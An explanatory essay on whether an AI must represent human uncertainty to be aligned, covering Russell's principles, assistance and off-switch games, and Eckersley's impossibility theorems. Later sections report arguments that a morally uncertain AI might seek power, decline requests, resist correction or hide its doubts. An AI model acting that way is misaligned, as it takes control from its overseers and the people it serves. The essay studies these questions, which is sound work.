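# Must an AI Represent Human Uncertainty to Be Aligned with Human Goals?

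## What the claim says and what would refute it

In AI research, alignment means that an AI system acts in line with what the people it serves want or value. People can seldom write down everything they care about, so a system that skillfully pursues a written target may do damage that nobody who wrote the target would have accepted. One response is to build the system to be unsure what people want and let it find out, instead of giving it a fixed target. Some researchers go further and hold that an AI system can serve people's goals only if it represents uncertainty, either its own about those goals or that of the people who have them. Others reply that a system can serve people by following instructions, obeying fixed priorities or keeping people's options open.

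The best-known form of the claim comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He set out three principles in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and repeats them in the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can. It should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and it should ultimately learn about them from what people do. Russell's statements differ on how long the uncertainty should last, and the principle in the essay covers only the start. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), he wrote that the machine "may never achieve complete certainty", and he told the journalist Maggie Jackson, in Skeptic (2024), that the uncertainty is permanent. The difference matters because a machine that becomes certain loses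 whatever benefit its uncertainty had for people.

Anca Dragan, a Berkeley roboticist and protégé of Russell's, summarized the claim for Jackson: "Uncertainty is the key foundation upon which alignment can rest." She illustrated it with two videos from her laboratory. In one, a robot arm carries a coffee mug high above a table, and a student playing the mug's owner pushes the arm down because a fall from that height would break the mug. When he lets go, the arm springs back to its old path. In the other video, the arm is uncertain about what he wants. It treats his push as evidence, and after one push it carries the mug a few inches above the table. Dragan's word "foundation" could mean that alignment is impossible without uncertainty, or only that uncertainty is a good basis for alignment.

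### Terms from decision theory

Russell and Dragan use the terms of decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. An example adapted from Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) illustrates these terms: an assistant goes out to buy fruit for a woman and does not know whether she prefers apples or oranges.

She prefers oranges to apples if she finds them more desirable. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes she prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a richer kind, in which the numbers also express how large the gaps between her preferences are. Probability here means degree of belief. If the assistant is fairly confident that she prefers oranges, the probability describes the assistant's belief, and she may know her own taste perfectly well.

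The expected utility of buying oranges is the average of how good that purchase would be for her under each possibility, weighted by how likely the assistant thinks each one is. Orthodox theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility. Because stakes matter as well as odds, an assistant who thinks oranges are more likely to be her favourite may still do better to buy apples if there is some chance that oranges make her ill. The assistant could also ask her first. Christiano notes that whether this is wise depends on how important the decision is to her, how confident the assistant already is and how annoying she would find the question.

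The theory usually assumes that a person can compare any two options. According to the encyclopedia's entry, however, it is far from clear that anyone should be able to compare, for example, two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Someone who cannot rank these has incomplete preferences. This differs from doubt, because she may have no hidden ranking that a machine could uncover with more data.

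### Whose doubt, and about what

An AI system might "represent uncertainty" in at least three ways. It may be unsure what a person wants. It may model the person's own doubts about the facts, her aims or what is right. Or the system and the person may tell each other what they are unsure about. People often wrongly treat an argument for one of these as an argument for the others.

Russell's principles concern the machine's uncertainty about the person's goals. He observes that AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that machines would be unsure of the state of the world and the effects of their actions, yet kept treating the objective as known. He narrows the claim by pointing out that uncertainty about goals changes behaviour only where further evidence about them may arrive. Suppose a machine gives probability *p* to one utility function, *u*₁, and 1 − *p* to another, *u*₂, and nothing it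 could ever observe would change *p*. It would rank its actions exactly as if it were certain of the single function *p*·*u*₁ + (1 − *p*)·*u*₂. Russell therefore defends uncertainty combined with a continuing way for people to reduce it.

A machine can have all of this and still attribute no doubts to the person. In the basic version of the assistance game, the model Russell uses, a human and a robot are both rewarded by the human's utility. The human knows that utility from the start, while the robot is uncertain about it.

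A doctor can be in the reverse position. She has read the test results and knows the diagnosis, but the patient in the waiting room does not. To decide when and how to tell him, she has to represent his uncertainty, though she does not share it. This is perspective-taking, which means modelling what another person believes, doubts and wants, as distinct from what is true. The doctor may also be uncertain about the patient's goals, such as whether he would accept an unpleasant treatment to live a few more years. If he has not decided either, his uncertainty adds to hers, and there may be no settled preference yet for her to discover.

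Evidence of one capacity is therefore not evidence of the other. A system may assign careful probabilities to what a user wants without modeling what she doesn't know, or it may identify exactly where she is confused but be certain and wrong about her goals.

A person's uncertainty and values are also mixed together in the evidence from which a machine is supposed to learn. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes an employee of an online shop who must decide whether to refund a customer for a product that may be defective. On the standard analysis, her choice depends on how likely she thinks it is that the customer is telling the truth (a probability) and how she values the money and the shop's return policy (a utility). She might therefore refuse out of suspicion or thrift. The robot in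 the paper does not have to separate these causes, because it learns directly how much she values each course of action as a whole. It is therefore unsure about what she prefers but has no separate account of what she doubts.

The exchange of doubts needs something more, a signal. Jackson visited the laboratory of Dylan Losey at Virginia Tech, where a robot arm wears inflatable bands. While a person guides the arm through a task, particular bands swell to show which aspect of the task the robot is still unsure about. Dragan's mug-carrying robot, by contrast, gave the student no such display. *Epistemic Misalignment in Human-AI Systems* sorts uncertainty by whether it arises in a human or in a machine, and by whether it stays internal or gets communicated. The scheme brings out an awkward possibility. According to the paper, when developers train a language model on people's preferences between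 answers, its hedged phrases reflect that training, while listeners take them as reports of belief. If so, a system could keep up its half of an exchange of doubts without having the doubts. (Whether language models grasp other people's doubts is an empirical matter, for the tests of those models.)

A recent version of the claim combines several of these. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that because nobody knows for certain what makes a human life go well, models must represent uncertainty, point out trade-offs and invite reflection. One of its reasons is that a system which always appears certain becomes an authority, while one that models uncertainty leaves moral responsibility with people. This supports showing doubt more than it supports the idea that a machine must be unsure what a particular user wants. The doubt in question is also about what is good for the user, which she may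 not know herself.

### How strong a precondition

Swartz (1997), in *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions*, defines the terms needed to test the claim. One condition is necessary for another if its absence guarantees the absence of the other, as lack of air rules out human life. It is sufficient if its presence guarantees the other. An uneventful flight from Calgary to Vancouver is sufficient for getting there but not necessary, because a traveller could also drive. So a single aligned system that does not represent human uncertainty would refute the claim that representing it is necessary, while a misaligned system that does represent it would refute only the claim that doing so is sufficient.

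It is easy to show that representing human uncertainty is not sufficient for alignment. A swindler, for example, may model his victim's doubts better than her friends do. In *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024) require much richer abilities of an AI system, but they grant that a system could have all of them and still be misaligned, if it ranked values differently or intended to be misaligned. Such cases do little harm to the position of proponents such as Russell, who attach other conditions to uncertainty, above all that the machine have no purpose of its own. The dispute is over whether representing uncertainty is necessary, a claim that has stronger and weaker forms.

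On the strongest version of the claim, representing uncertainty is part of what "alignment" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) has a parallel about memory: if remembering means tracking one's past experiences, nobody can remember a lecture that has not yet happened. One coherent counterexample, even an imaginary one, defeats a claim of this kind. Christiano's essay contains a possible counterexample. He calls an AI aligned with a person, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". On this definition, an assistant that believes H likes apples, and buys apples, is aligned even if H prefers oranges and the assistant never doubted its belief. The assistant's aim is to get whatever H wants, and apples are only its guess about that, so the definition allows for doubt but does not require it. A proponent can adopt another definition,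 but then needs a reason for it other than saving the claim.

A weaker and more interesting version holds that uncertainty is necessary for a given class of designs. In the encyclopedia's entry on conditions, using the key is necessary for opening a locked front door, provided that one opens it in the normal way and without violence. Breaking the door down does not refute this claim. Benavoli and colleagues prove a result of this type. In their model, a robot may act at once, do nothing, or defer to a human, who can let it proceed or switch it off. If the human is boundedly rational, meaning that her choices are subject to errors or limits, the robot stays under her supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about her utility function. If she is fully rational, they find, it always stays under supervision. To refute such a theorem, a critic has to find a design that meets all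 its assumptions but violates its conclusion, which would mean the proof contains a mistake. A design outside the class does not refute the theorem, but it limits the theorem's value. The conclusion also concerns supervision, so applying it to alignment requires a separate argument.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie described a cause as an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. Uncertainty about goals might fit this description if it is an indispensable part of one combination of features that produces a well-behaved machine, while other combinations produce one without it. Swartz gives a plainer example. A portable cassette player seems to need good batteries, but it only needs a source of power, which an adapter can also supply. Perhaps people need an AI system to respond to correction, and uncertainty is one of several ways to achieve that.

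*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, lists Russell among writers who support "the necessity of implementing uncertainty" in the moral decisions of autonomous agents for them to be aligned. Russell's own essay is more guarded. He concedes that if people could specify their objectives completely and correctly, a machine with a fixed objective would suffice, though he thinks this is unlikely ever to happen. So the claim cannot cover every machine. Khamassi and colleagues remark that an aircraft's autopilot does its calculations without needing to imagine that there are people on board. Passengers don't need it to represent their uncertainty, and Russell could accept it as one of his exceptions.

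Russell says that in all other cases the machine "will necessarily be uncertain" about people's objectives while obliged to pursue them. But when designers cannot state what people want, their ignorance does not give the machine a probability distribution over what people want. A machine can have a fixed target that is wrong without being uncertain about it. And a machine that carries out instructions and stops when told to may hold no probabilities about anyone's wishes. A machine of this second kind would be a counterexample to Russell's claim if it were aligned in open-ended work, where nobody can write the objective down in full.

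The most modest version of the claim is that representing uncertainty is useful in practice. A single case neither confirms nor refutes this. A series of fair comparisons would count against it if the feature brought no gain, or if the added questions and delay outweighed the gain. Jackson reports that in early user studies, people who worked with uncertain robots did better with less time and effort. Such results support only the claim of usefulness, because a design that outperforms the alternatives in a study has not been shown to outperform every possible alternative. The direction of causation can also be unclear. In the encyclopedia's example, a man named Lambert tends to be present at good seminars, either because he makes them good or because he has a knack for picking them. Similarly, voicing doubt at the right moments may make assistants better, or assistants that are better in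 general may be more likely to voice it. Only an experiment that adds or removes the doubt and changes nothing else can show which explanation is right.

We need to define "aligned" and "representing uncertainty" before looking for counterexamples. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. He draws a comparison with the law of negligence, which judges an act by what was knowable at the time. A system that did no harm in a trial is therefore not yet a counterexample to the claim that alignment requires representing uncertainty. The definition of "representing uncertainty" must also exclude some well-behaved systems, because if a proponent may say that every such system must have been uncertain in some implicit way, no observation could refute the claim. A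 usable criterion, in the spirit of Russell's remark about evidence, is that the system gives weight to more than one account of what the person wants (or doubts), and that the weights shift with what she says and does.

### What "meaningful" might add

Someone may admit that an autopilot is aligned but deny that it is aligned in any meaningful sense. "Meaningful" can stand for quite different requirements.

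Alignment may require good outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes a minimalist conception, which ties AI to some plausible scheme of human value and avoids unsafe results, from a maximalist one, which seeks the correct or best scheme. It also distinguishes several targets for alignment. An AI might follow a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if rational and informed, her interests, or the values that she or her society holds. The role of uncertainty depends on the target. An AI that aims at revealed preferences always has reason to doubt its conclusions because, as Gabriel notes, many different reward functions fit any observed behaviour equally well. One that aims at what the person would want if informed has to work out what she does not know, and so has to consider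 her own uncertainty. One that follows instructions to the letter may not need to represent either kind of uncertainty, but it risks giving her, like King Midas, what she asked for instead of what she wanted.

"Aligned" may instead mean that the system accepts correction. Benavoli and colleagues study this property, and it is the subject of the best-known proof in this literature, the off-switch game. A system can accept correction without producing good outcomes, and vice versa. A machine might successfully promote a woman's long-term values by taking decisions out of her hands, while one that always stopped on command might obediently help her ruin herself.

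The last possible meaning of "meaningful" is that the system understands the person. Khamassi and colleagues call a system weakly aligned if it behaves acceptably without understanding the values at stake. For example, a program can protect privacy by withholding listed categories of personal data without understanding what privacy means to anyone. Dignity can't be reduced to a list, and for values like it they want strong alignment, which requires the ability to understand what human values are, reason about agents' intentions and represent the effects of actions. If "meaningful" means this, the definition gives a proponent of perspective-taking part of the conclusion, but not all of it, because the three requirements cover values, intentions and effects but not a person's doubts. The proponent would still have to show that nobody can understand what a person values or intends without also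 understanding what she is unsure of.

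## Philosophical arguments about whether alignment includes understanding a person's doubts

The main philosophical case for necessity starts from the ordinary fact that people often haven't made up their minds. Suppose a woman has inherited her mother's house and can't decide whether to sell it. An AI assistant handles her letters, bills and appointments. If it sold the house tomorrow, it would act on a decision she never made. A proponent can turn such cases into an argument:

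1. An AI system is aligned with a person only if it acts on what she wants.
2. What people want is often unsettled.
3. A system that treats an unsettled aim as settled serves an aim the person does not hold.
4. So an aligned system must represent the fact that the aim is unsettled.

The argument concerns the person's own uncertainty, so an assistant with no doubts of its own could satisfy the conclusion.

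As it stands, the argument is not valid. The first three premises show at most that an aligned system does not treat unsettled aims as settled. To reach the conclusion, a proponent must add that a system can avoid doing so only by representing the aims as unsettled. Most of the dispute is over this missing premise, though the stated premises also have problems.

### The stated premises

Whether the first premise is true depends on which of the targets Gabriel distinguishes an AI should aim for. If the target is the woman's instructions, her indecision poses no problem, because the assistant can wait until she gives one. If the target is her interests, the assistant might serve her by arranging a sale she doesn't yet want. The premise fits best if the target is her wants or values, but someone must still decide whether her present wants count or the ones she would have on reflection. A commenter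 on *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, a 2025 post on the AI Alignment Forum, imagines having grown up believing that slavery was natural and good, and asks whether their hopes for the future would then have included keeping it. An AI that matched those hopes would satisfy the first premise on its plainest reading. If that seems wrong, then even values a person feels sure of are open to revision, and more of people's aims are unsettled than they realize.

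The second premise is hard to deny, but it covers several states of mind. The woman may lack a fact, such as what the house would sell for. She may not have thought about the matter, or she may know everything relevant and still feel torn. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, notes that some learning systems let people answer that they don't know which of two options is better, or that they don't mind. The systems then treat the answer as no information, or as a sign that the options are about equally good. He thinks the answer sometimes means that the person is torn between objectives she cannot trade off against each other.

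Spizzirri (2026) notes in *The Specification Trap* that the same choice may express a deep commitment, a whim or a misunderstanding, so a system that learns from choices may have trouble telling settled aims from unsettled ones.

The third premise is ambiguous, because "treats as settled" can describe what a system believes or what it does. Suppose the assistant wrongly believes that the woman wants to keep the house. It pays the insurance, which she would want whether she sold or not. Its mistake makes no difference until it does something that fits only one of her options, such as turning a buyer away. Sometimes it can't avoid this. If a buyer's offer expires tonight and nobody can reach her, accepting the offer and letting it lapse each favour one outcome, and it would be odd to call the assistant misaligned whatever it does. A more defensible version of the premise is that a system should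 not needlessly settle a question the person has left open. Because that version is about conduct, it is easier to see that the argument lacks a reason why the right conduct would require representing the person's uncertainty.

### Responding to a doubt without representing it

A blind man walking home with his guide dog reaches a junction, isn't sure which way to turn, and slows down. The harness goes slack, and the dog has learned to stop when this happens and wait for a command. The dog can respond to his doubt usefully and at the right moment without weighing two accounts of where he wants to go or understanding that he is unsure.

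Similarly, suppose a pensions office asks new members to choose between two funds by ticking one of two boxes. If a member ticks both or neither, the office's rule is that the clerk puts the money in a safe account and writes to ask which fund the member wants. This rule protects undecided members from having strangers decide for them, even if the clerk has never wondered why people hesitate over pensions.

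These cases yield the main objection to the argument. An undecided person needs a system's behavior to change appropriately with her doubts. A model of her doubts can achieve this, but so can other mechanisms, such as habits and rules that respond to outward signs of doubt. If any of these other mechanisms is good enough, the missing premise is false and the conclusion does not follow.

Neither the dog nor the clerk weighs several accounts of what the person wants. A proponent could still say that the dog represents the man's doubt because something in its nervous system registers the slack harness, but that stretches "represent" too far. A proponent would do better to point to the dog's trainer and whoever wrote the rule. They foresaw that people lose their way and leave forms half finished, and they prepared a response. Perhaps good conduct toward undecided people always requires someone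 to have thought about their doubts. This is plausible, but the requirement falls on the people who build a system, and they can meet it without putting a model of doubt into the system.

The strongest reply is that such agents fail in situations their training or rule did not cover. Suppose the blind man walks at his usual pace while telling a friend on the phone that he isn't sure he should go to his hospital appointment. The harness stays taut, so the dog takes him to the hospital. Or suppose a member ticks one box and writes in the margin that her husband told her to, and that she doesn't really understand the difference. The rule counts one tick as a decision, but a clerk who understood the rule's purpose would put the form aside.

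Spizzirri makes a similar point about values by comparing a lookup table with a calculator. A table that lists "2" beside "1+1" gives the same answer as a calculator, but only the calculator does arithmetic. He suspects that systems trained to score well on a fixed measure of human approval resemble the table. In one of his examples, an assistant learns to get explicit approval before it does anything important. Its users grow attached to it and begin approving things they would once have refused. Their approval is still explicit but no longer free, and the trained rule misses the change because it only checks whether approval was explicit.

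The reply shows that fixed responses are brittle, but it doesn't show that representing doubts solves the problem. Spizzirri's own requirement is what the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza call guidance control, the capacity to recognize morally relevant features of a situation and to respond differently when the reasons differ. This is also a kind of responsiveness, though far richer than the dog's, and he concedes that nobody yet knows whether it can serve as a practical test. A system that represents doubts can also face situations nobody foresaw. If the woman's assistant divides its probabilities between "she will want to sell" and "she will want to keep it", it leaves out the possibility that she might let her cousin live there.

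*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here for himself, considers how often such failures matter. He observes that philosophers spend much of their time working out how a concept applies to unfamiliar cases, and that AI systems will have to do this constantly. Often there is no objectively correct way to apply the concept to a new case, but people still care which way an AI chooses. His example is whether moral practices that grew up around human beings permit medical experiments on pigs. But he also thinks that many such mistakes are survivable, that most of the really dangerous things an AI might do are easy to recognize as wrong, and that a well-behaved AI can often just ask when it is unsure. His main exception is manipulation. A very capable AI could influence people in ways they can't follow, so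 it would need to apply the concept of manipulation to new cases in ways they would endorse, even when they couldn't check.

Carlsmith's advice to ask can be written as a rule. A clerk told by the pensions office to send anything unusual to a supervisor will handle many unforeseen cases without any model of the members' minds. The rule fails when a case looks normal but isn't, as with a single confident tick or a fond user's approval. In a narrow job, then, responding to the outward signs of doubt can be enough. In open-ended work, people's doubts take forms nobody listed in advance, so a system needs some general ability to detect them. Modelling what people are unsure of is the natural way to do this, though none of these arguments shows that it is the only way.

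### When there is nothing to be uncertain about

A second objection is that unsettled aims are not a kind of uncertainty, even if a system should register them. The woman may be unsure whether the roof will last the winter, but there is a fact about whether it will, and she can assign a probability to it. If she is torn between keeping the house she grew up in and paying for her son's education, there may be no fact about which she prefers or which would be better. Philosophers call two goods incommensurable when no common scale measures both.

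Suppose a buyer raises his offer by £500. If the woman had considered selling and keeping exactly equal, the extra money would make her prefer to sell, but in hard choices it usually doesn't. So she seems neither to prefer one option nor to be indifferent. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that two such options may still be comparable, through a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being "on a par". Others would say that one option really is better for the woman but she can't tell which, in which case £500 might easily leave her as unsure as before. Her continued hesitation doesn't show which view is right, since we would expect it under either.

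The difference affects what a machine does. Suppose the assistant gives equal probability to two utility functions. On the first, keeping the house is worth 10 and selling it 0. On the second, keeping it is worth 0 and selling it 8. The expected utility is 5 for keeping and 4 for selling, so the assistant favours keeping. If better offers raise the second function's value for selling from 8 to 11, the expected utility of selling becomes 5.5 and the assistant favours a sale. Its recommendation changes when that value passes 10. Russell remarks that uncertainty about goals matters only where more evidence may arrive. If the woman is torn, and not ignorant of her own preference, she has no preference for evidence to reveal. Unless she forms one later, the assistant will therefore act exactly as if it were certain of an exchange rate between her childhood home and her son's education that she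 has never accepted.

Spizzirri objects to assistance games by drawing on Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy can conflict without there being any correct way to weigh them. If Berlin was right, the human utility function that the robot is supposed to learn does not exist. A robot that is unsure which utility function a person has cannot represent the possibility that she has none. This is a good objection to representing unsettled aims as uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but it depends on Berlin's view, which Spizzirri supports partly by noting its influence. It also doesn't rule out other representations, such as incomplete preferences.

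Spizzirri answers that incomplete preferences only postpone the problem, because the system must still choose when it has to act. It can use a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or consult a person, and consulting a person about every decision is impractical. But people are in the same position. The woman will eventually sell the house or keep it, and nobody infers from her choice that she had a secret exchange rate all along, or that she betrayed her values by choosing without one.

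### Eckersley's theorems

Eckersley shows mathematically how much a ranking must leave open to respect certain moral judgments. He starts from impossibility theorems in population ethics, which compares outcomes containing different numbers of people. The simplest one he discusses, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, works roughly as follows. Everyone in population A is very happy, and equally so. Population B contains the same people, slightly happier, plus a great many others whose lives are barely worth living. Most people would agree that B is no worse than A. Population C contains everyone in B, but all have the same low level of welfare, slightly above that of the people added in B. If the added group was large enough, the gain in equality makes C at least as good as B. Population D is C with everyone a little happier, so it is clearly better than C. But lives in D are still barely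 worth living, and a very happy population such as A seems at least as good as any number of lives like that. Together, these judgments imply that D is better than itself, because D is better than C, which is at least as good as B, which is at least as good as A, which is at least as good as D.

No complete ranking of the four populations can respect all four judgments. Eckersley therefore considers incomplete rankings. In his first setting, the system may declare two outcomes incomparable, which leaves a judgment unmet but does not reverse it. He proves that at least two of the judgments in such a cycle must go unmet in this way. If only one pair were incomparable, the remaining comparisons would form a chain from one member of the pair to the other and so rank them.

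In his second setting, the system assigns probabilities to complete rankings. It might assign a 70% probability to A being better than D. Every complete ranking violates at least one judgment in the cycle, so the probabilities of violating each judgment must add up to at least 1. In a cycle of *n* judgments, at least one judgment therefore has a probability of at least 1/*n* of being violated, which is at least 25% for the four populations above. Eckersley argues that learning values from people does not avoid this problem. If the system learns a complete ranking, its supervisors' choices between pairs of outcomes will already contain the conflict.

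Eckersley concludes that AI systems in high-stakes work should not use complete rankings as their goals. The theorems alone do not support this conclusion, because one could instead keep the complete ranking and give up one of the judgments. Some philosophers do accept that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a small happy one. Eckersley says it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a machine while there is so little agreement about it. That view is sensible, but it is a moral premise, not part of the proof. The result also does not apply to systems that do not rank outcomes, such as the clerk with his rule. And it concerns uncertainty about what is good for a population, so a system could have all the uncertainty the theorems require without knowing what any particular person is unsure of.

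An incomplete ranking also doesn't determine what a system should do when two options are incomparable. The system could do nothing, ask for supervision, choose at random or look for a third option, but Eckersley finds none of these ideal. With probabilities, the system can follow a more flexible rule. It takes the option most likely to be best if that option leads by some margin, and otherwise it asks.

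Eckersley ends by conjecturing that powerful agents with fixed, open-ended goals will nearly always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain goals will not, unless the others are a probable threat to a wide range of objectives. He offers no proof of either conjecture. The exception in the second is also large, because people who can switch a machine off might be such a threat.

### Moral doubt and obedience

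*A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* gives a reason to doubt the second conjecture. It argues that an AI that is properly unsure about ethics may have grounds not to serve people faithfully. Philosophers have not settled what values are, so a competent thinker should be uncertain too. Some of the possibilities conflict with obedience. There may be an objective morality that overrides what humans want, or an AI's real values may be the ones it would reach on reflection, which might match no human's. The post suggests that a wise person in this position would gather generally useful resources, avoid moral catastrophes and wait until the questions have answers. A wise AI would seemingly do the same for itself, so an uncertain AI might seek power after all.

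The AI in this argument is unsure what is right, whereas Russell's machine is unsure what people want. A machine whose only goal is to satisfy a woman's preferences has a reason to listen to her, because she is the best source of evidence about them. A machine whose goal is to do what is right has the same reason only if she is a good source of evidence about ethics, and the post takes a low view of human competence in ethics. It reaches the same conclusion about correction, since an AI with better judgment would often have to accept correction from people who are wrong. It also warns that training for obedience may distort an AI's philosophical reasoning or teach it to conceal its doubts.

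One commenter replies that obedience matters less than safety. If an early, very capable AI declined a request because it was unsure the request was right, the commenter would count that as a success, provided the AI did not go on to do something irreversible. The commenter also denies that moral doubt has to make an AI less accepting of correction. An AI could value a relationship in which the people responsible for it can always change it, however unsure it is about what those people want and what is good. Growing confidence in that value would not prevent people from correcting a bad AI, since the value includes letting them alter it. The post's author objects that a good philosopher would doubt this value too. The commenter answers that wanting something is not a belief. An AI may be unsure how best to describe its values, or whether it would endorse them on reflection, and still act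 on them in the meantime.

The question is whether doubting a value on philosophical grounds makes someone less likely to act on it. In people it often doesn't, and someone who can't say why promises are binding usually keeps them anyway. The post explicitly assumes an AI whose philosophical beliefs can affect its motives, and the conflict disappears in a system where they can't. Whether that assumption holds depends on how the system was built, so philosophy alone can't settle it. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, by Dale and Saad, offers a useful test case in evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that natural selection shaped moral beliefs for reasons unrelated to their truth. These arguments can recommend drastic changes to human values. In Dale and Saad's view, an approach to alignment that can't cope with them is incomplete, and an AI that abandons its alignment on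 hearing them is probably vulnerable in other ways.

A different response is to ask how much of human moral thinking a safe AI needs to share. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that an AI with quite alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. He notes that image classifiers make mistakes no human would make but are still reliable enough for much practical use. He concedes that an AI that optimized the whole future for even slightly wrong values might produce a result worthless to people. But he thinks developers should aim instead for AIs that follow instructions and refuse certain kinds of action, such as resisting shutdown. These AIs would refuse in the way an honest person refuses to lie, without calculating how to bring about the most honesty.

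If this is right, an AI could be safe without settling ethics or understanding people's doubts in anything like the way humans do. Its good conduct would also not depend on ignorance of what people want, which it might lose as it learned more. But Carlsmith describes relying on such refusals in AIs smarter than humans as extremely dangerous, and wants developers to move quickly to something better. An AI with long-term goals might find a harmful route that none of its refusals covers, and the stranger its motives are, the harder its behavior is to predict. His argument is also about safety, so someone who thinks alignment requires more than safety can accept all of it.

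*Positive Alignment* expects more of AI, on the model of a doctor who promotes a patient's health rather than merely following his orders. The paper recommends humility about what makes a life good. It reviews four families of theory, on which a good life consists in pleasure, satisfied desires, things such as friendship that are good whether or not one wants them, or the exercise of virtues such as courage, and it does not choose among them. It argues that people and communities should decide for themselves what their AI systems promote, because a system that quietly steered everyone toward one idea of the good would be paternalistic even if well-intentioned.

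The paper calls its programme "necessary", meaning that the field of alignment research needs it in addition to work on safety. It is more cautious about the benefits, saying that failures such as flattery and low epistemic humility "may be better addressed" through its approach. It also accepts that some people will want a system that just follows instructions and should be free to have one. That concession would be strange if a system had to represent doubts about the good life to be aligned with them. The paper therefore argues that its approach is useful, not that alignment is impossible without it. It does include pluralism in its definition of positive alignment, but much of that pluralism could come from institutions instead of from within each system. If a town's schools, clinics and churches each ran an assistant that followed their own idea of a good life, residents would have several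 ideas to choose from, even if none of the assistants represented any doubt about its own.

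## Proofs that an AI unsure of human goals will defer

Philosophy has not settled whether a machine must be unsure about people to treat them well, partly because there are so many kinds of machine. A proof can settle the question for one kind, once the machine's aims and abilities are specified. The best-known proofs concern an AI that is uncertain about a person's goals, and they show when it will prefer to propose an action and let a human decide.

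### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) formally defined the assistance game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The human and the robot share a reward that depends on the state of the world, both players' actions, and a parameter θ that describes what the human cares about. θ is set at random at the start. The human observes it, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. At each step, both players see the state of the world, act, and see each other's action. Both then receive the human's reward, and the world moves to a new state. The best pair of strategies has the highest expected total reward, where later rewards may count for less than earlier ones.

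A robot can share a human's reward without copying her desires. If a woman wants coffee in the morning, the robot should work to get coffee for her, not for itself.

Because the robot learns from what the human does, she has a reason to teach it. In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two office supplies and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.48, she slightly prefers staples and would make two of them if she thought only about her own items. A robot that began with every value of θ equally likely would then infer that θ is below a half and make 90 staples, which are worth 46.8 to her, while 50 of each would be worth 50. She does better to make one of each, provided the robot understands this as a sign that she values them almost equally. She loses 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's.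 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as if the robot were not there is not, in general, the best way to teach it.

They also prove that some optimal pair of strategies lets the robot choose its actions using only the current state and its belief about θ. Statisticians would call the belief a "sufficient statistic", which means that the robot can discard the rest of what it has seen without doing worse. But the belief isn't necessary, because a table listing the right action for every possible history would work equally well. Nobody could write such a table for a sizable task, though.

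### The off-switch game

Later in the same year, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied this framework to a single decision. The robot has one action in mind, and *U* is the action's value to the human, which she knows and the robot does not. The robot moves first, and the human gets a move only if it proposes the action and waits. Both players receive the same payoff:

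| The robot's move | The human would switch it off | The human would let it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Propose and wait (defer) | 0 | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The result depends on the human's answer being connected to *U*. If she decided by flipping a coin, so that the robot got to proceed with probability *p* whatever the action was worth, deferring would be worth *p* times the expected value of *U*. That can't be more than the better of acting and switching off, so the robot would never gain by waiting.

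A rational human, by contrast, lets the robot proceed exactly when *U* is zero or more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a human, deferring is never worse than either alternative. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her, deferring is strictly better than both.

The proof is short. Compared with acting at once, deferring changes the result only where the action would do harm, and there the human prevents it. Compared with switching off, deferring changes the result only where the action would do good, and there she lets it go ahead. The robot's incentive to defer, Δ, is its gain over the better of the two alternatives, so it equals the smaller of these two benefits:

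Δ = min { E[*U* | *U* > 0] · P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] · P(*U* < 0) }

E is an average over the robot's beliefs, and P is a probability. Neither term can be negative, and both are positive if the robot thinks benefit and harm are both possible. Even if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good for her, the remaining 1% gives it a reason to wait.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this reasoning "exactly analogous" to a theorem about the value of information. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sketches the version that I. J. Good proved in 1967. Someone who must choose now takes the option with the highest expected utility on her present beliefs. If she can first learn something at no cost, she takes whichever option is best given what she learns. On average she cannot expect to do worse by learning first, because the option she would have picked anyway is still there.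 Good's proof assumes that she maximizes expected utility and is certain to revise her probabilities by the standard rule, which is called conditionalization. A rational human's answer tells the robot whether *U* is positive or negative, which is all it needs to know to choose between acting and doing nothing. (Neth shows that deferring and learning come apart when the answer may be misleading.)

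### Booking a hotel

Russell's *Human Compatible* has a numerical example, which Neth retells with an AI assistant called Rob and its user, Alice. Rob is deciding whether to book her an expensive hotel. It thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. The expected value of booking is therefore 10, and since doing nothing is worth 0, Rob would book if it could not ask. If it asks, there is a 60% chance that she approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that she refuses, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

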